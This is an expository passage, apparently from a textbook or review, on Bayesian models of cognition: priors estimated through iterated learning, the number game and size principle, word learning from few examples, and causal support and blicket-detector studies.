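Tauber and Steyvers (2013), in *Inferring Subjective Prior Knowledge*, collected more answers from each person and used them to estimate the prior. The 25 students answered all five versions of seven of the original questions. They also answered a new question, for which no environmental data could supply a prior, about how long a man would live if they met him in 2075, after great medical advances.

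The researchers assumed that each answer was a single random draw from the student's posterior and that the prior was a bell curve, an Erlang distribution or a power law. They then used Bayesian statistics to find which prior and parameters would make the observed answers most probable. For the six quantities with known distributions, the estimated priors had much the same form as the real distributions, although those for life spans, run times and pharaohs' reigns were slightly too high. The estimated prior for life spans in 2075 had an average of 105 years.

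For waiting times, however, the method gave an Erlang distribution, whereas Griffiths and Tenenbaum had found a power law. Tauber and Steyvers could not tell whether the difference came from the participants or the methods. They had also pooled the answers of all 25 students, so the result describes the group and does not answer the objection about individuals.

### Iterated learning

In iterated learning, each learner sees data produced by the previous learner, adopts a hypothesis and uses it to produce data for the next. The method comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proved that a chain of Bayesian learners can converge on their prior. The probability that a learner far down the chain adopts a hypothesis then equals the hypothesis's prior probability,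 whatever data the first learner saw.

For a chain in which each learner has one teacher, the proof needs four conditions:

- All learners have the same prior.
- They know how their teacher's hypothesis produces data, so they use the correct likelihood.
- They pick a hypothesis at random in proportion to its posterior. A hypothesis with a posterior of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being the one they adopt.
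- The chain can eventually get from any hypothesis to any other, and it does not go round them in a fixed cycle.

Suppose that the teachers' hypotheses already follow the prior. Their data then occur with the overall probabilities P(d), and the next learner adopts h with probability

Σ P(h|d) × P(d) = P(h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. The fourth condition ensures that it gets there from any starting point. Intuitively, the original data enter the chain only once, whereas the prior influences every learner.

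A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose learners choose between two languages, A and B, and give A a prior of 0.8. Each hears one sentence, which points to the teacher's language 90% of the time and to the other language 10% of the time. If the first teacher speaks B, the first learner adopts A with probability 0.37, the second with probability 0.57 and the third with probability 0.68. The probability levels off at the prior, 0.80.

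The third condition is easy to break. Suppose learners always adopt the most probable language. If the sentences are reliable enough, one that points to B makes them choose B despite the prior. Learners then copy what they hear, with errors equally likely in both directions, and in the long run half of them speak each language. If the sentences are 70% reliable, the prior outweighs any single sentence and everyone ends up speaking A. A researcher who estimated the prior from these chains would get 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, instead of 0.8. Griffiths and Kalish show that for such learners the outcome generally depends on the amount and accuracy of the data as well as on the prior.

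*Iterated learning*, by Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky, tried the method with people learning how one quantity depends on another, as stopping distance depends on speed. Some chains began with a falling line, others with a curve or a random relationship. Within eight generations, learners in every chain were producing rising straight lines. Earlier research had found that people learn such relationships most easily, so they probably expect them. But tired or careless participants might also drift towards the easiest answer, and the study had no independent measure of the prior.

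### Making a chain out of one person

Lewandowsky and colleagues solved both problems by returning to everyday quantities, whose true distributions they knew, and running each chain within a single participant. Their 35 participants, in Australia and Louisiana, made 20 predictions for each of eight quantities, in mixed order. Each chain began with one of five values of t. After that, the computer picked each new t at random between zero and the participant's previous answer for that quantity.

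This makes the two-example model easy to test. Once t falls below the smallest example a person remembers, the person answers with that example. All later values of t will also be below it, so the answer should never change again. In simulations, at least 94% of people had reached this point after ten predictions for every quantity except movie grosses, where 77% had.

The participants did not settle on constant answers. In their last ten predictions, each additional million dollars a movie had already made raised the prediction by $0.86 million on average, and only one of the 35 people showed no upward slope. For poems and pharaohs, the average slopes were 0.65 and 0.82, with three exceptions each. For run times, 16 people showed no upward slope, but the Bayesian model also predicts a nearly flat line unless the movie has already been running for a long time.

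The pooled answers also resembled the true distributions, whose shapes differed between quantities, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. The match was imperfect, and the spread was wrong for movie grosses and pharaohs' reigns, for example. Lewandowsky and colleagues compared the pooled answers with each model's predictions. The Bayesian model was more accurate for four of the six quantities they analysed. Its typical error for pharaohs was 3.3 years, compared with 16.9 for the two-example model. The two-example model was slightly better for poems and life spans.

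Lewandowsky and colleagues report that the chains converged within one to four predictions, meaning that the starting value no longer made a statistically significant difference. This is weak evidence of convergence, because only about seven people had each starting value and the test was strict. For pharaohs, the starting value made no significant difference even in the first answers, when t ranged from 1 to 23 years.

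The experiment rules out the idea that people rely on the same two examples every time. It gives weaker evidence about how well each person knows the true distribution, because the detailed comparison again used pooled answers. It also doesn't rule out reasoning from examples in general, since a person might remember many examples and retrieve a few new ones for each question. If the person ignored those below t and picked one of the rest with probability proportional to 1/T, the answers would be approximately random draws from the Bayesian posterior. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could not distinguish such a person from one who calculates the full posterior.

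## Learning a word or a concept from a few examples

A child who hears the word "dog" has to choose among sets, such as all dogs, all Dalmatians or all animals, whereas the students who predicted movie grosses chose among single numbers. Children learn words mainly from positive examples, meaning things the word applies to, since parents seldom point out things it doesn't apply to. Positive examples never contradict a set that is too large. Every dog is also an animal, so a child who thinks "dog" means "animal" could see a thousand dogs without discovering the mistake.

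Joshua Tenenbaum developed a model of how people avoid this error. He applied it to a guessing game about numbers and, with Fei Xu, to word learning.

### The number game

In a number game, a computer program accepts only some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. A player sees one or more randomly chosen numbers that the program accepts and has to work out which others it would accept. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum had eight people rate, for 30 numbers at a time, how likely the program was to accept each one.

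After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. Numbers that resembled 16 got slightly higher ratings, so 8 scored higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rated the other powers of two near one and everything else near zero. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the ratings fell gradually on either side, dropping below one half for numbers more than two or three beyond the examples. Tenenbaum argued that a single Bayesian model produces both the all-or-nothing pattern and the gradual one, which many psychologists had attributed to two separate mental systems, one that applies rules and one that judges similarity.

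Each hypothesis in this model is a set of numbers that the program might accept. Of the 5,083 hypotheses, 33 are mathematical, such as the odd numbers, the squares, the multiples of six and the numbers ending in 3. The other 5,050 are intervals, one for each possible pair of endpoints. Tenenbaum chose these types because earlier research on which digits people find similar had revealed groups of both kinds, such as 2, 4 and 8, or 1, 2, 3 and 4.

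The prior splits half the probability equally among the mathematical hypotheses. It divides the other half among the intervals in proportion to s × e^(−s/10), where s is the size of the interval, so intervals of about ten numbers get the most. Because there are so many intervals, each mathematical hypothesis starts out more than 60 times as probable as any interval.

### The size principle

The likelihood follows from the assumption that the examples are a random sample of the numbers the program accepts. If a hypothesis h contains |h| numbers, the chance of drawing any particular one is 1/|h|. The draws are independent and can repeat, so their probabilities multiply. A set X of n examples therefore has the likelihood

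P(X|h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

if h contains all the examples, and zero if it does not. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. Smaller hypotheses have higher likelihoods, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. The factor of 1/T that favoured smaller totals for movies is the same principle applied to one example.

Six numbers from 2 to 64 are powers of two, and fifty numbers up to 100 are even. Both sets contain 16, which has a likelihood of 1/6 if the hypothesis is powers of two and 1/50 if it is even numbers. That favours powers of two by about 8 to 1. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, the ratio is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, even though all four numbers are even. If they had been drawn at random from all the even numbers, it would be a suspicious coincidence for all four to be powers of two.

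The likelihood alone would favour sets that fit the examples too narrowly. "Powers of two except 32" has only five members, so the same four examples favour it over the full set of six by (6/5)⁴, or about 2 to 1. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, uses this case to show why the model also needs a prior that gives unnatural sets low probability. Tenenbaum's prior gives this set zero probability because it is not among the 5,083 hypotheses. If every possible subset had the same prior, the most probable hypothesis would always be the set containing only the examples, and a learner would never generalize beyond them.

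### Averaging over hypotheses

A player who is unsure which hypothesis is right can still judge a new number. The model adds up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that contain it:

P(y accepted | X) = Σ P(h|X), summed over every h that contains y

A simplified version, with four hypotheses and equal priors, shows how this works.

| Hypothesis | Size | Posterior after 16 | Posterior after 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
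|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two | 6 | 0.51 | 0.9998 |
| Squares | 10 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.06 | 0.0002 |

After 16 alone, the probability for 32 is 0.51 + 0.12 + 0.06, or 0.69, because 32 belongs to every set except the squares. For 36 it is 0.49, and for 10 only 0.06. Numbers that share more with 16 have higher probabilities, which looks like a judgment of similarity. After all four examples, the same calculation gives 32 a probability of almost one and puts 36 and 10 close to zero, as if the player were following a rule.

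Four examples do not always lead to a rule. The smallest interval that contains 16, 23, 19 and 20 has eight members, and the interval from 15 to 24 has ten, so the likelihood ratio between them is only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1. Many overlapping intervals therefore remain plausible, and averaging over them gives the gradual decline in people's ratings.

Tenenbaum compared the model with two simpler versions. One drops the size principle and treats all hypotheses that fit the examples alike, apart from their priors. Its predictions are good after one example but still too vague after four. The other keeps the size principle but uses only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood instead of averaging over hypotheses, so it generalizes far too little after one example. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's average ratings, compared with 74% without the size principle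 and 47% without averaging.

These figures come from eight people and a few trials that Tenenbaum had designed to be clear cases. On 51 sets of numbers from a much larger experiment, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.66 with people's answers, which means they accounted for about 44% of the variation. A neural network trained first on the Bayesian model and then on human answers reached 0.81 (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026, *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*). The model is better at explaining why generalization changes from one pattern to another than at predicting individual judgments.

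### One Dalmatian or three

Suppose someone points to a Dalmatian and calls it a "fep". The word could name a subordinate category (Dalmatians), a superordinate one (animals) or the basic-level category in between (dogs), the level people normally use to name things. If two more Dalmatians are called feps, all three meanings are still possible. But if "fep" meant "dog", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three examples were Dalmatians, so the size principle predicts that people will now favour "Dalmatian".

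Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, tested this with 22 students. The students helped a puppet called Mr. Frog, who speaks a different language, pick out the objects he wanted. On each trial they saw one or three pictures labelled with a new word, then chose the other things it applied to from 24 pictures of animals, vegetables and vehicles. The three examples might be three Dalmatians, three kinds of dog or three kinds of animal, and there were corresponding sets for peppers and trucks.

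Xu and Tenenbaum also tested 36 three- and four-year-olds with toys, asking "Is this a fep?" about ten toys in turn. The table gives the percentage of objects that each group accepted. Basic-level matches include other breeds of dog, and superordinate matches include other animals.

| Examples | Basic-level matches, adults | Basic-level matches, children | Superordinate matches, adults | Superordinate matches, children |
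|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 76% | 40% | 9% | 17% |
| Three from one subordinate category | 16% | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Three from one basic-level category | 91% | 75% | 4% | 8% |
| Three from one superordinate category | 91% | 88% | 87% | 62% |

With one example, or with three from the same subordinate category, both groups accepted about 95% of that category's other members, but the examples affected how far they extended the word beyond it. People were much less willing to call a terrier a fep after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one, and more willing after seeing three different kinds of dog.

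An earlier experiment, with another 36 children, gave weaker results. These children chose freely among all 24 toys, and they accepted 31% of the basic-level matches after one example and 13% after three from the same subordinate category. After seeing three different dogs, peppers or trucks, they accepted 47%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Xu and Tenenbaum suspected that choosing from so many toys was too demanding. They also thought the Dalmatians, which came from a line of toys based on a popular film, were unusually attractive, so they used terriers in the later experiment.

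### A tree of categories

The hypotheses in the word-learning model are the branches of a tree, in which Dalmatians are grouped within dogs and dogs within animals. Tenenbaum and colleagues calculate that, for twenty objects, a tree that splits in two at every fork narrows the million or more possible groups to 19.

Xu and Tenenbaum built their tree from the adults' ratings of how similar the objects were. A standard clustering procedure joined the most similar objects first, then the most similar groups, until it had joined everything. Each group is a hypothesis, except for two that distinguished near-identical objects. Nobody can count the dogs a learner has in mind, so the model measures a group's size by the average dissimilarity of its members. The prior depends on how much tighter a group is than the next larger group containing it, which favours distinctive categories. For instance,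 one group is roughly dogs with a lot of white on them. It is smaller than the group of all dogs, so its likelihood is slightly higher, but its prior is less than a fifth as large.

The model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the adults' choices and at 0.91 with the children's. Multiplying the priors for the basic-level categories (dogs, peppers and trucks) by ten raised the correlation for adults to 0.99 but lowered it for children to 0.89. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned from long experience that new nouns usually name basic-level categories, and that young children have not.

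These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each compares the model with only twelve averages, and the tree may partly reflect the choices it is supposed to predict, because the adults rated similarity just after the word-learning task and were told to use the aspects of the objects that had mattered to them there. This does not affect the main finding, because the tree is the same for one Dalmatian as for three. The model takes the tree as given and does not explain how a child discovers that categories form a tree.

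The size principle can also apply without a tree. In 2002, Sandeep Prasada and colleagues showed people an irregularly shaped object made of an unfamiliar material. People preferred to call it "some blicket", as if the word named the material. When they saw several identical objects, they preferred "a blicket", as if it named the kind of object. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that people distinguish more shapes than materials, so a category based on shape is usually smaller. If the word named a material, it would be a suspicious coincidence for several objects to have the same odd shape. But Xu and Tenenbaum devised this explanation after the fact, and it also needs a prior that initially favours materials over irregular shapes.

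### Who chose the examples

The size principle is valid only if the examples are drawn from the concept. Suppose that someone picks numbers without knowing what the program accepts, and then tests each one. If they pick 16, 8, 2 and 64 and the program accepts them all, the fact that all four are powers of two is a coincidence in the choice of numbers and is no evidence about the program. Every hypothesis that contains the four numbers has a likelihood of one, whatever its size. Researchers call this weak sampling, and they call drawing examples from the concept strong sampling.

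Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people make this distinction, using unfamiliar computer-drawn objects. For some children, the experimenter pointed to three similar objects from one subordinate category and called each a fep. For others, she named only the first object and offered a sticker to any child who could find two more feps. To win the sticker, children picked objects very like the first, and she told them they were right. Both groups saw essentially the same three feps, but the second group had picked two of them without knowing what the word meant.

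Children applied the word only to other members of the subordinate category when the experimenter had chosen the examples, but extended it to the basic-level category when they had chosen the examples themselves. Adults did the same. This is strong evidence for the Bayesian account, because a learner who only eliminated hypotheses or associated words with features would have had the same information in both conditions. The difference may be smaller than it first appeared, though, because *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (Lewis and Frank, 2016) repeated the test in five experiments and found a weaker effect when it combined the results.

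Teachers don't choose their examples at random either. Someone teaching the word for "dog" would probably show several breeds, so three Dalmatians from a helpful teacher should point even more strongly to the narrow meaning than three drawn at random. Xu and Tenenbaum treat random sampling as a first approximation. Their experiment cannot distinguish it from deliberate teaching, since both predict that children will generalize more narrowly when the experimenter chooses the examples.

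### Constraints, similarity and association

Before the Bayesian model, many psychologists thought that children start with fixed constraints on what words can mean and then eliminate whatever the examples contradict. Ellen Markman proposed that children assume a new noun refers to whole objects of the same kind, which excludes meanings such as "the front half of a dog". A further preference for basic-level categories would explain how a child can learn "dog" from a single example, but it would make "Dalmatian" and "animal" harder to learn. Elimination also cannot explain why seeing three Dalmatians has a different effect from seeing one, because the second and third contradict no additional hypotheses.

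One fix is for the learner to always choose the smallest category that fits the examples, which linguists call the subset principle. This matches what people do after three examples, but after one Dalmatian it would exclude all other dogs, whereas adults accepted most of them.

Explanations based on similarity have the opposite problem. If people compare each new object with the examples they remember, they should generalize gradually from one Dalmatian, and they do. But two more Dalmatians hardly change how similar a terrier is to the examples, so people should stay about as willing to call it a fep. Xu and Tenenbaum tried both the average and the highest similarity to the examples, and neither reproduced how people narrow the word's meaning.

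Associative models, in which learners gradually link words to the features that accompany them, fail to explain the narrowing for a related reason. Every Dalmatian has the features of Dalmatians, dogs and animals, so all of these features accompany the word "fep" every time, however many Dalmatians the learner sees. Xu and Tenenbaum also checked whether hearing the word more often could explain the narrowing. In the experiment where they asked about each toy in turn, children who saw one toy heard its name three times, as often as children who saw three toys, but only those who saw three toys narrowed the word's meaning.

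Xu and Tenenbaum accept that an associative network could do better if it learned faster from more specific features. That would amount to building in a version of the size principle. Their results therefore support the size principle more directly than they support the idea that people calculate posteriors.

### Does the effect depend on timing?

In *Learning Words*, Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) proposed an explanation based on attention and memory. When three Dalmatians are side by side, people can easily compare them and notice shared details, such as the spots. They then remember those details and look for them in other objects. This should happen much less when the examples appear one at a time, as they usually do in everyday life.

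When Spencer and colleagues showed all three pictures on the screen together, they found the usual result. Adults accepted 48% of the basic-level matches after one example and 11% after three from the same subordinate category. When the pictures appeared one at a time, for a second each, the effect reversed, and adults accepted 31% after one example and 53% after three. Showing six examples in succession at a single location did not bring back the usual result. Adults accepted 40% after one example and 52% after six, although the size principle predicts that six examples should narrow the meaning even more than three.

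The experiments with successive pictures also differed from the original in that the trials with several examples always came before those with one. Spencer and colleagues ran two control experiments with this order and simultaneous pictures. In the first, people accepted 25% of basic-level matches after one example and 17% after three. In the second, they accepted 16% and 11%. Spencer and colleagues concluded that the order made no difference, but these gaps are much smaller than the one between 48% and 11%.

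Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, separated the effects of order and timing in 12 online experiments with 50 participants each. When single examples came first, the narrowing was large in all six experiments (1.1 to 1.4 standard deviations), whether the pictures appeared together or in succession. When the sets of three came first, the effect was close to zero with simultaneous pictures and slightly reversed with successive ones. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who have already seen three Dalmatians treat the next one as a fourth example, so they give it a narrow meaning too. But the results were much the same when the single Dalmatian had a different name, which should have signalled a new category. They reply that people may not have paid much attention to the names, because they were not tested on them.

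Testing one group of people with one example and another group with three avoids order effects, and Xu and Tenenbaum had tested the children this way. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves (2015), in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)*, did the same with 511 adults online. They found the narrowing whether the pictures appeared together or one after another, and also when the three pictures were identical. This last result seems to conflict with the finding that naming one toy three times is not enough, unless people took the identical pictures to show three separate objects.

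Timing probably still has some influence. In Lewis and Frank's experiments where the sets of three came first, people accepted more basic-level matches if they had seen the three pictures in succession. Spencer's account predicts that difference, but Xu and Tenenbaum's model does not, because timing plays no part in it. Lewis and Frank speculate that successive pictures are harder to take in and leave people less certain. Jenkins and colleagues (2021) disagree in *Learning words in space and time*, which presents a model that simulates the activity of populations of neurons over time. The model reproduces both the original narrowing and its reversal with successive pictures.

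## Learning which causes produce which effects

A child learns from word meanings which objects belong together, but also needs to know what causes what in order to change anything. The evidence about causes is just as incomplete. A patient can see that her headache went away after she took a pill, but not whether the pill cured it. Most Bayesian models of how people infer causes use causal graphs.

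### Causal graphs

A causal graph represents each variable as a point, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the formalism in the 1980s. In *A theory of causal learning in children* (2004), Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues proposed that children's causal knowledge takes this form.

Suppose jogging makes people fitter and makes them lose weight. The graph has one arrow from jogging to fitness and another from jogging to weight loss. Fitness and weight loss will tend to go together, but among people who jog equally, one should carry no information about the other, as long as nothing else links them. This is an example of the causal Markov condition, which holds that once you know a variable's direct causes, only its effects can give you more information about it.

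The arrows also distinguish observing something from bringing it about. If you notice that a friend has lost weight, you have some reason to think he jogs and is therefore fitter. If a surgeon removed the fat, his weight no longer depends on whether he jogs, so the weight loss gives you no reason to think he jogs or is fitter.

When two causes share an effect, evidence for one can count against the other. John's cough makes lung disease more probable, but learning that he has a cold makes the disease less probable again, because the cold is enough to explain the cough. Psychologists call this explaining away.

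Adding the probability of each effect given its causes turns a graph into a generative model. The learner has to find out whether an arrow exists (structure) and how strong the influence is (a parameter). Tenenbaum and Griffiths argued in *Structure learning in human causal induction* that the leading psychological theories dealt only with strength.

### Two measures of strength

In a typical experiment, participants learn how many mice express a certain gene after an injection, and how many do without one. The simplest measure of the injection's strength is the difference between the two rates, where e is the effect and c the cause:

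ΔP = P(e|c) − P(e|no c)

In 1997 Patricia Cheng proposed another measure, causal power:

power = ΔP / (1 − P(e|no c))

*Structure and strength in causal induction* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2005) compares two imaginary chemicals, each tested on 60 mice with another 60 left untreated. The first raises the number of mice expressing a gene from 30 to 36, and the second from 54 to 60. Both raise the proportion of mice expressing the gene by 0.1, so ΔP is 0.1 for each. But the first chemical could have changed 30 mice and changed only 6, so its causal power is 0.2. The second changed all 6 of the mice it could have changed, so its causal power is 1.

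Neither measure shows whether a link exists. Both depend only on the rates, so they don't distinguish a sample of 8 mice from one of 8,000. A real cause can also have a small value. For example, David Shanks put ΔP for smoking and lung cancer at about 0.00083.

### Weighing a link against no link

Griffiths and Tenenbaum's own measure, causal support, is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

support = log [P(data | link) / P(data | no link)]

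It is positive when the data favour a link and negative when they favour its absence. Calculating it requires averaging over the unknown strengths.

In a simplified version, 8 mice receive an injection and 8 do not. If the injection affects gene expression, each group has its own unknown rate of expression; otherwise, all 16 mice share one rate. Every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the data come in.

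With a link, every total from 0 to 8 is then equally likely in each group, so each of the 81 possible pairs of totals has a probability of 1/81. Without a link, every overall total from 0 to 16 has a probability of 1/17, and for a given total, every set of that many mice is equally likely to be the ones that express the gene. There are 12,870 ways to choose 8 mice from 16, and 784 of those have 6 in the injected group and 2 in the other. The probability of that result without a link is therefore 784/12,870 × 1/17, or 0.36%.

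| Injected mice with the gene active | Untreated mice with the gene active | Probability with a link | Probability without a link | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 1.8 to 1 against a link |
| 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1.2% | 0.36% | 3.4 to 1 for a link |
| 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.2% | 0.0005% | 2,700 to 1 for a link |

A result of 4 and 4 favors the model without a link, even though the model with a link can fit it by setting both rates to one half. The model with a link also allows for results such as 8 and 0 or 1 and 7, and the probability it gives to those is unavailable for 4 and 4. This is the Bayesian Occam's razor. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it gives less to each one than a simpler model gives to the results it predicts. The preference for simplicity comes from the likelihood and appears even when the two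 models have equal priors. The size principle works the same way, since "even numbers" spreads its probability over fifty numbers and "powers of two" over six.

Causal support makes a more specific assumption about how causes combine. The background has some probability w₀ of producing the effect, the candidate cause has a probability w₁, and each gets an independent chance. The effect fails to occur only if both fail, so

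P(e|c) = 1 − (1 − w₀)(1 − w₁) = w₀ + w₁ − w₀w₁

This is the noisy-OR model. All values of w₀ and w₁ are equally likely before the data are seen, and causal power is the value of w₁ that best fits the data. The main difference from the simplified version is that a cause can only raise the rate. If 6 of the injected mice and 2 of the others express the gene, the ratio becomes 4.9 to 1 for a link, and if 4 in each group do, it becomes 2.0 to 1 against. If 2 of the injected mice and 6 of the others express it, the simplified version again favours a link by 3.4 to 1, whereas the noisy-OR model gives 5.3 to 1 against the injection producing the effect. Griffiths and Tenenbaum use a different formula for causes that prevent an effect.

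### Comparing the measures with people's judgments

Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested the measures on two earlier sets of experiments, one by Marc Buehner and Cheng and the other by Lober and Shanks, and on new data from 108 students. They also tested χ², the statistic from the standard test of whether two variables are related. The table shows how closely each measure correlated with average ratings.

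| Data | ΔP | Causal power | Causal support | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buehner and Cheng, causes that produce an effect | 0.889 | 0.881 | 0.968 | 0.889 |
| Buehner and Cheng, causes that prevent an effect | 0.800 | 0.912 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Lober and Shanks, summarized data | 0.980 | 0.581 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Griffiths and Tenenbaum, new data | 0.943 | 0.660 | 0.952 | 0.965 |

Causal support is the only measure that does well throughout, although its lead is sometimes tiny and χ² does better on the new data. Griffiths and Tenenbaum also stretched or compressed each measure's scale to fit the ratings, which somewhat inflates all the correlations.

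The patterns that other measures cannot produce are better evidence. When the cause makes no difference to the rate, ΔP is zero, and so is causal power wherever it is defined, but people's ratings still fall as the effect becomes rarer. Causal support explains why. If all 8 untreated mice and all 8 injected mice express the gene, the injection could not have raised the rate, and the ratio is close to even, at 1.4 to 1 in favor of a link. If no mouse in either group expresses it, the injection failed in all eight mice where it could have had an effect, and the ratio is 9 to 1 against a link.

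The 108 students also rated chemicals with a ΔP of 0.4. They gave lower ratings when the effect appeared in 70 of 100 treated mice and 30 of 100 untreated mice than when the counts were 100 and 60, or 40 and 0. Causal power cannot explain this dip, because it rises steadily with the rate among untreated mice. Causal support is lowest for the middle pair because chance differences between groups are larger when rates are near one half.

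Sample size also affects people's causal judgments. Griffiths and Tenenbaum gave 20 people cards describing studies in which some mice were injected with a chemical, and asked them to rank the studies by how likely the chemical was to affect the expression of a gene. When half of the injected mice and none of the others expressed the gene, 17 people ranked larger studies higher. When no mouse in either group expressed it, 16 ranked larger studies lower.

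People can also judge a treatment when there is no untreated group, even though ΔP and causal power are undefined in that case. One recovery after a new treatment gives a ratio of 1.5 to 1 in favor of a causal link. Twenty recoveries out of twenty raise the ratio to only 3.6 to 1, because the patients might have recovered anyway. Adding twenty untreated patients who all stay ill raises it to about 13 billion to 1. In a card-ordering task, 15 of 20 people put all the cards in the order that causal support predicts. That order is fairly obvious, but a theory of causal learning should predict it.

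It is less clear what the ratings measure. When researchers ask how likely an injection is to activate a gene that would otherwise be inactive, the answers are closer to causal power. Griffiths and Tenenbaum expected this, because the question is about strength. But they had the 108 students rate each chemical on a scale from not causing the gene to be expressed to causing it every time, which also sounds like a question about strength. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, point out that studies often leave "causal strength" undefined, so an odd pattern of ratings may reflect how people read the question.

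The uniform prior on strength is also doubtful. In *Bayesian Generic Priors for Causal Learning*, Lu, Yuille and colleagues (2008) cite experiments in which people gave more weight to causal power and the base rate of the effect than causal support does, and less to sample size. They propose that people expect causes to be few and strong, and report that a model with this prior accounts for judgments of both structure and strength. Yeung and Griffiths (2015) measured the prior by iterated learning and found support for only half of this proposal. People expected causes to work almost every time, but showed no sign of expecting a strong candidate cause to go with a weak background.

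### The blicket detector

Adults bring years of experience to questions about cause and effect. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel studied causal learning in young children with a machine that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain objects on it. The experimenter tells the child that "blickets" make the machine go, and secretly controls which objects do.

In 2004, Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik tested three- and four-year-olds on backwards blocking using the blicket detector, a machine that plays music when blocks called blickets are placed on it. Blocks A and B activated the machine together twice, and then A activated it alone. Children said that A was a blicket but often said that B was not. In a comparison condition, C and D activated the machine together, but C then failed to activate it alone, and children concluded that D was the blicket. Children judged B and D differently even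 though the two blocks had accompanied the music equally often.

Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues, in *Bayes and blickets*, explain this with a small Bayesian model. Each block is a blicket with prior probability ρ, independently of the others, and the machine goes if and only if at least one blicket is on it. The four hypotheses are that neither block is a blicket, only A is, only B is, or both are. When A and B activate the machine together, they eliminate only the hypothesis that neither is a blicket, so the probability for each block rises to

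ρ / (1 − (1 − ρ)²) = 1 / (2 − ρ)

When A works alone, its probability becomes one. The earlier music then gives no evidence about B, whose probability falls back to ρ.

| Probability that B is a blicket | Initially | After A and B together | After A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blickets rare, ρ = 1/6 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Blickets common, ρ = 5/6 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Sobel and colleagues tested the effect of ρ by first showing children that either 2 or 10 of 12 identical blocks activated the machine. Almost all the children in both groups then said that A was a blicket. Four-year-olds usually said that B was a blicket if blickets were common, and that it was not if they were rare.

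Griffiths and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 college students, using pencils that supposedly contained "super lead" and testing five base rates between 1/6 and 5/6. They set ρ to the proportion the students had seen and fitted no parameters, and the model's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings. The predictions of causal power correlated at only 0.325 because it ignores the base rate of causes.

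A simpler explanation, however, would be that people use logic to work out that A is a blicket and fall back on the base rate only for B, which logic leaves undecided. To test this, Griffiths and colleagues showed 20 students evidence from which logic alone could not identify any of three objects. Super pencils were rare, and the detector was activated by A and B together, then by A and C together. The model gives A a probability of 0.88 and B and C 0.27 each. On a scale from 0 to 10, the students' average ratings were 6.7 for A and 3.4 for B and C. As the model predicts, A was rated highest, and the ratings for B and C were above the starting level of 2.5. But the differences were smaller than the model predicts, which the correlation of 0.98 between model and ratings does not show. Edwards's participants similarly revised their estimates by too little.

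Sixteen four-year-olds saw the same sequence with blocks. They called A a blicket more often than B and C, and they were less likely to call B and C blickets than X and Y, a new pair that had simply activated the machine together. They accepted X and Y as blickets 87% of the time, although the model gives each a probability of 0.55. Children evidently do not say "yes" in proportion to the model's probabilities, so these results support only its predictions about which blocks children will accept more often than others.

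### Could children be learning associations?

In Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's standard theory of associative learning, a surprising outcome strengthens associations only with things that are present. B is absent when A activates the machine by itself, so this theory cannot explain why children change their minds about B. Later associative models explain this change by allowing an association to weaken when the outcome occurs without the object.

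Griffiths and colleagues argue that most associative models could not explain why children preferred X and Y to B and C, because each of the four blocks had accompanied the music once, alongside another block. Their claim seems too strong. In a model that weakens the associations of absent objects, B's association with the music should weaken when A and C activate the machine. C's should strengthen less than X's or Y's, because A already makes the music less surprising.

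The effect of whether blickets are rare or common is harder for associative accounts to explain, because the events involving A and B are identical in both conditions. An associative model could give new blocks a higher starting association when blickets are common, but a single number cannot distinguish a box in which every block works 10% of the time from one in which 10% of the blocks work every time. That difference affects what one should infer when a block fails.

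Griffiths and colleagues tested this with 24 students. During training, half of them saw pencils that each either always or never activated the detector. The other half saw pencils labelled as containing super lead activate it only some of the time. Everyone then saw pencil B fail once on its own, and then saw A and B together activate the detector twice. Students trained with the reliable detector gave B an average rating of 0.6 out of 10, while those trained with the unreliable one gave it 3.8. When B failed three times on its own, even students trained with the unreliable detector gave it only 0.9. People were adjusting the likelihood as well as the prior, which is hard to explain by counting how often B accompanied the effect.

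### Where people depart from the models

The order of the cases doesn't affect causal support, because their likelihoods multiply, but it does affect people's judgments when they see cases one at a time. People tend to base each judgment on what they have seen since their previous one, and Ambuehl and colleagues report a similar bias towards recent evidence when people learn whole graphs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum reanalysed Lober and Shanks's one-at-a-time experiments using only the cases in each block. Causal support predicted the overall averages well, with a correlation of 0.895, but its correlations with individual judgments were only 0.35 to 0.47, and in two of the three experiments it did no better than ΔP. Favouring recent cases would make sense if causes could change over time, but the model assumes that they do not.

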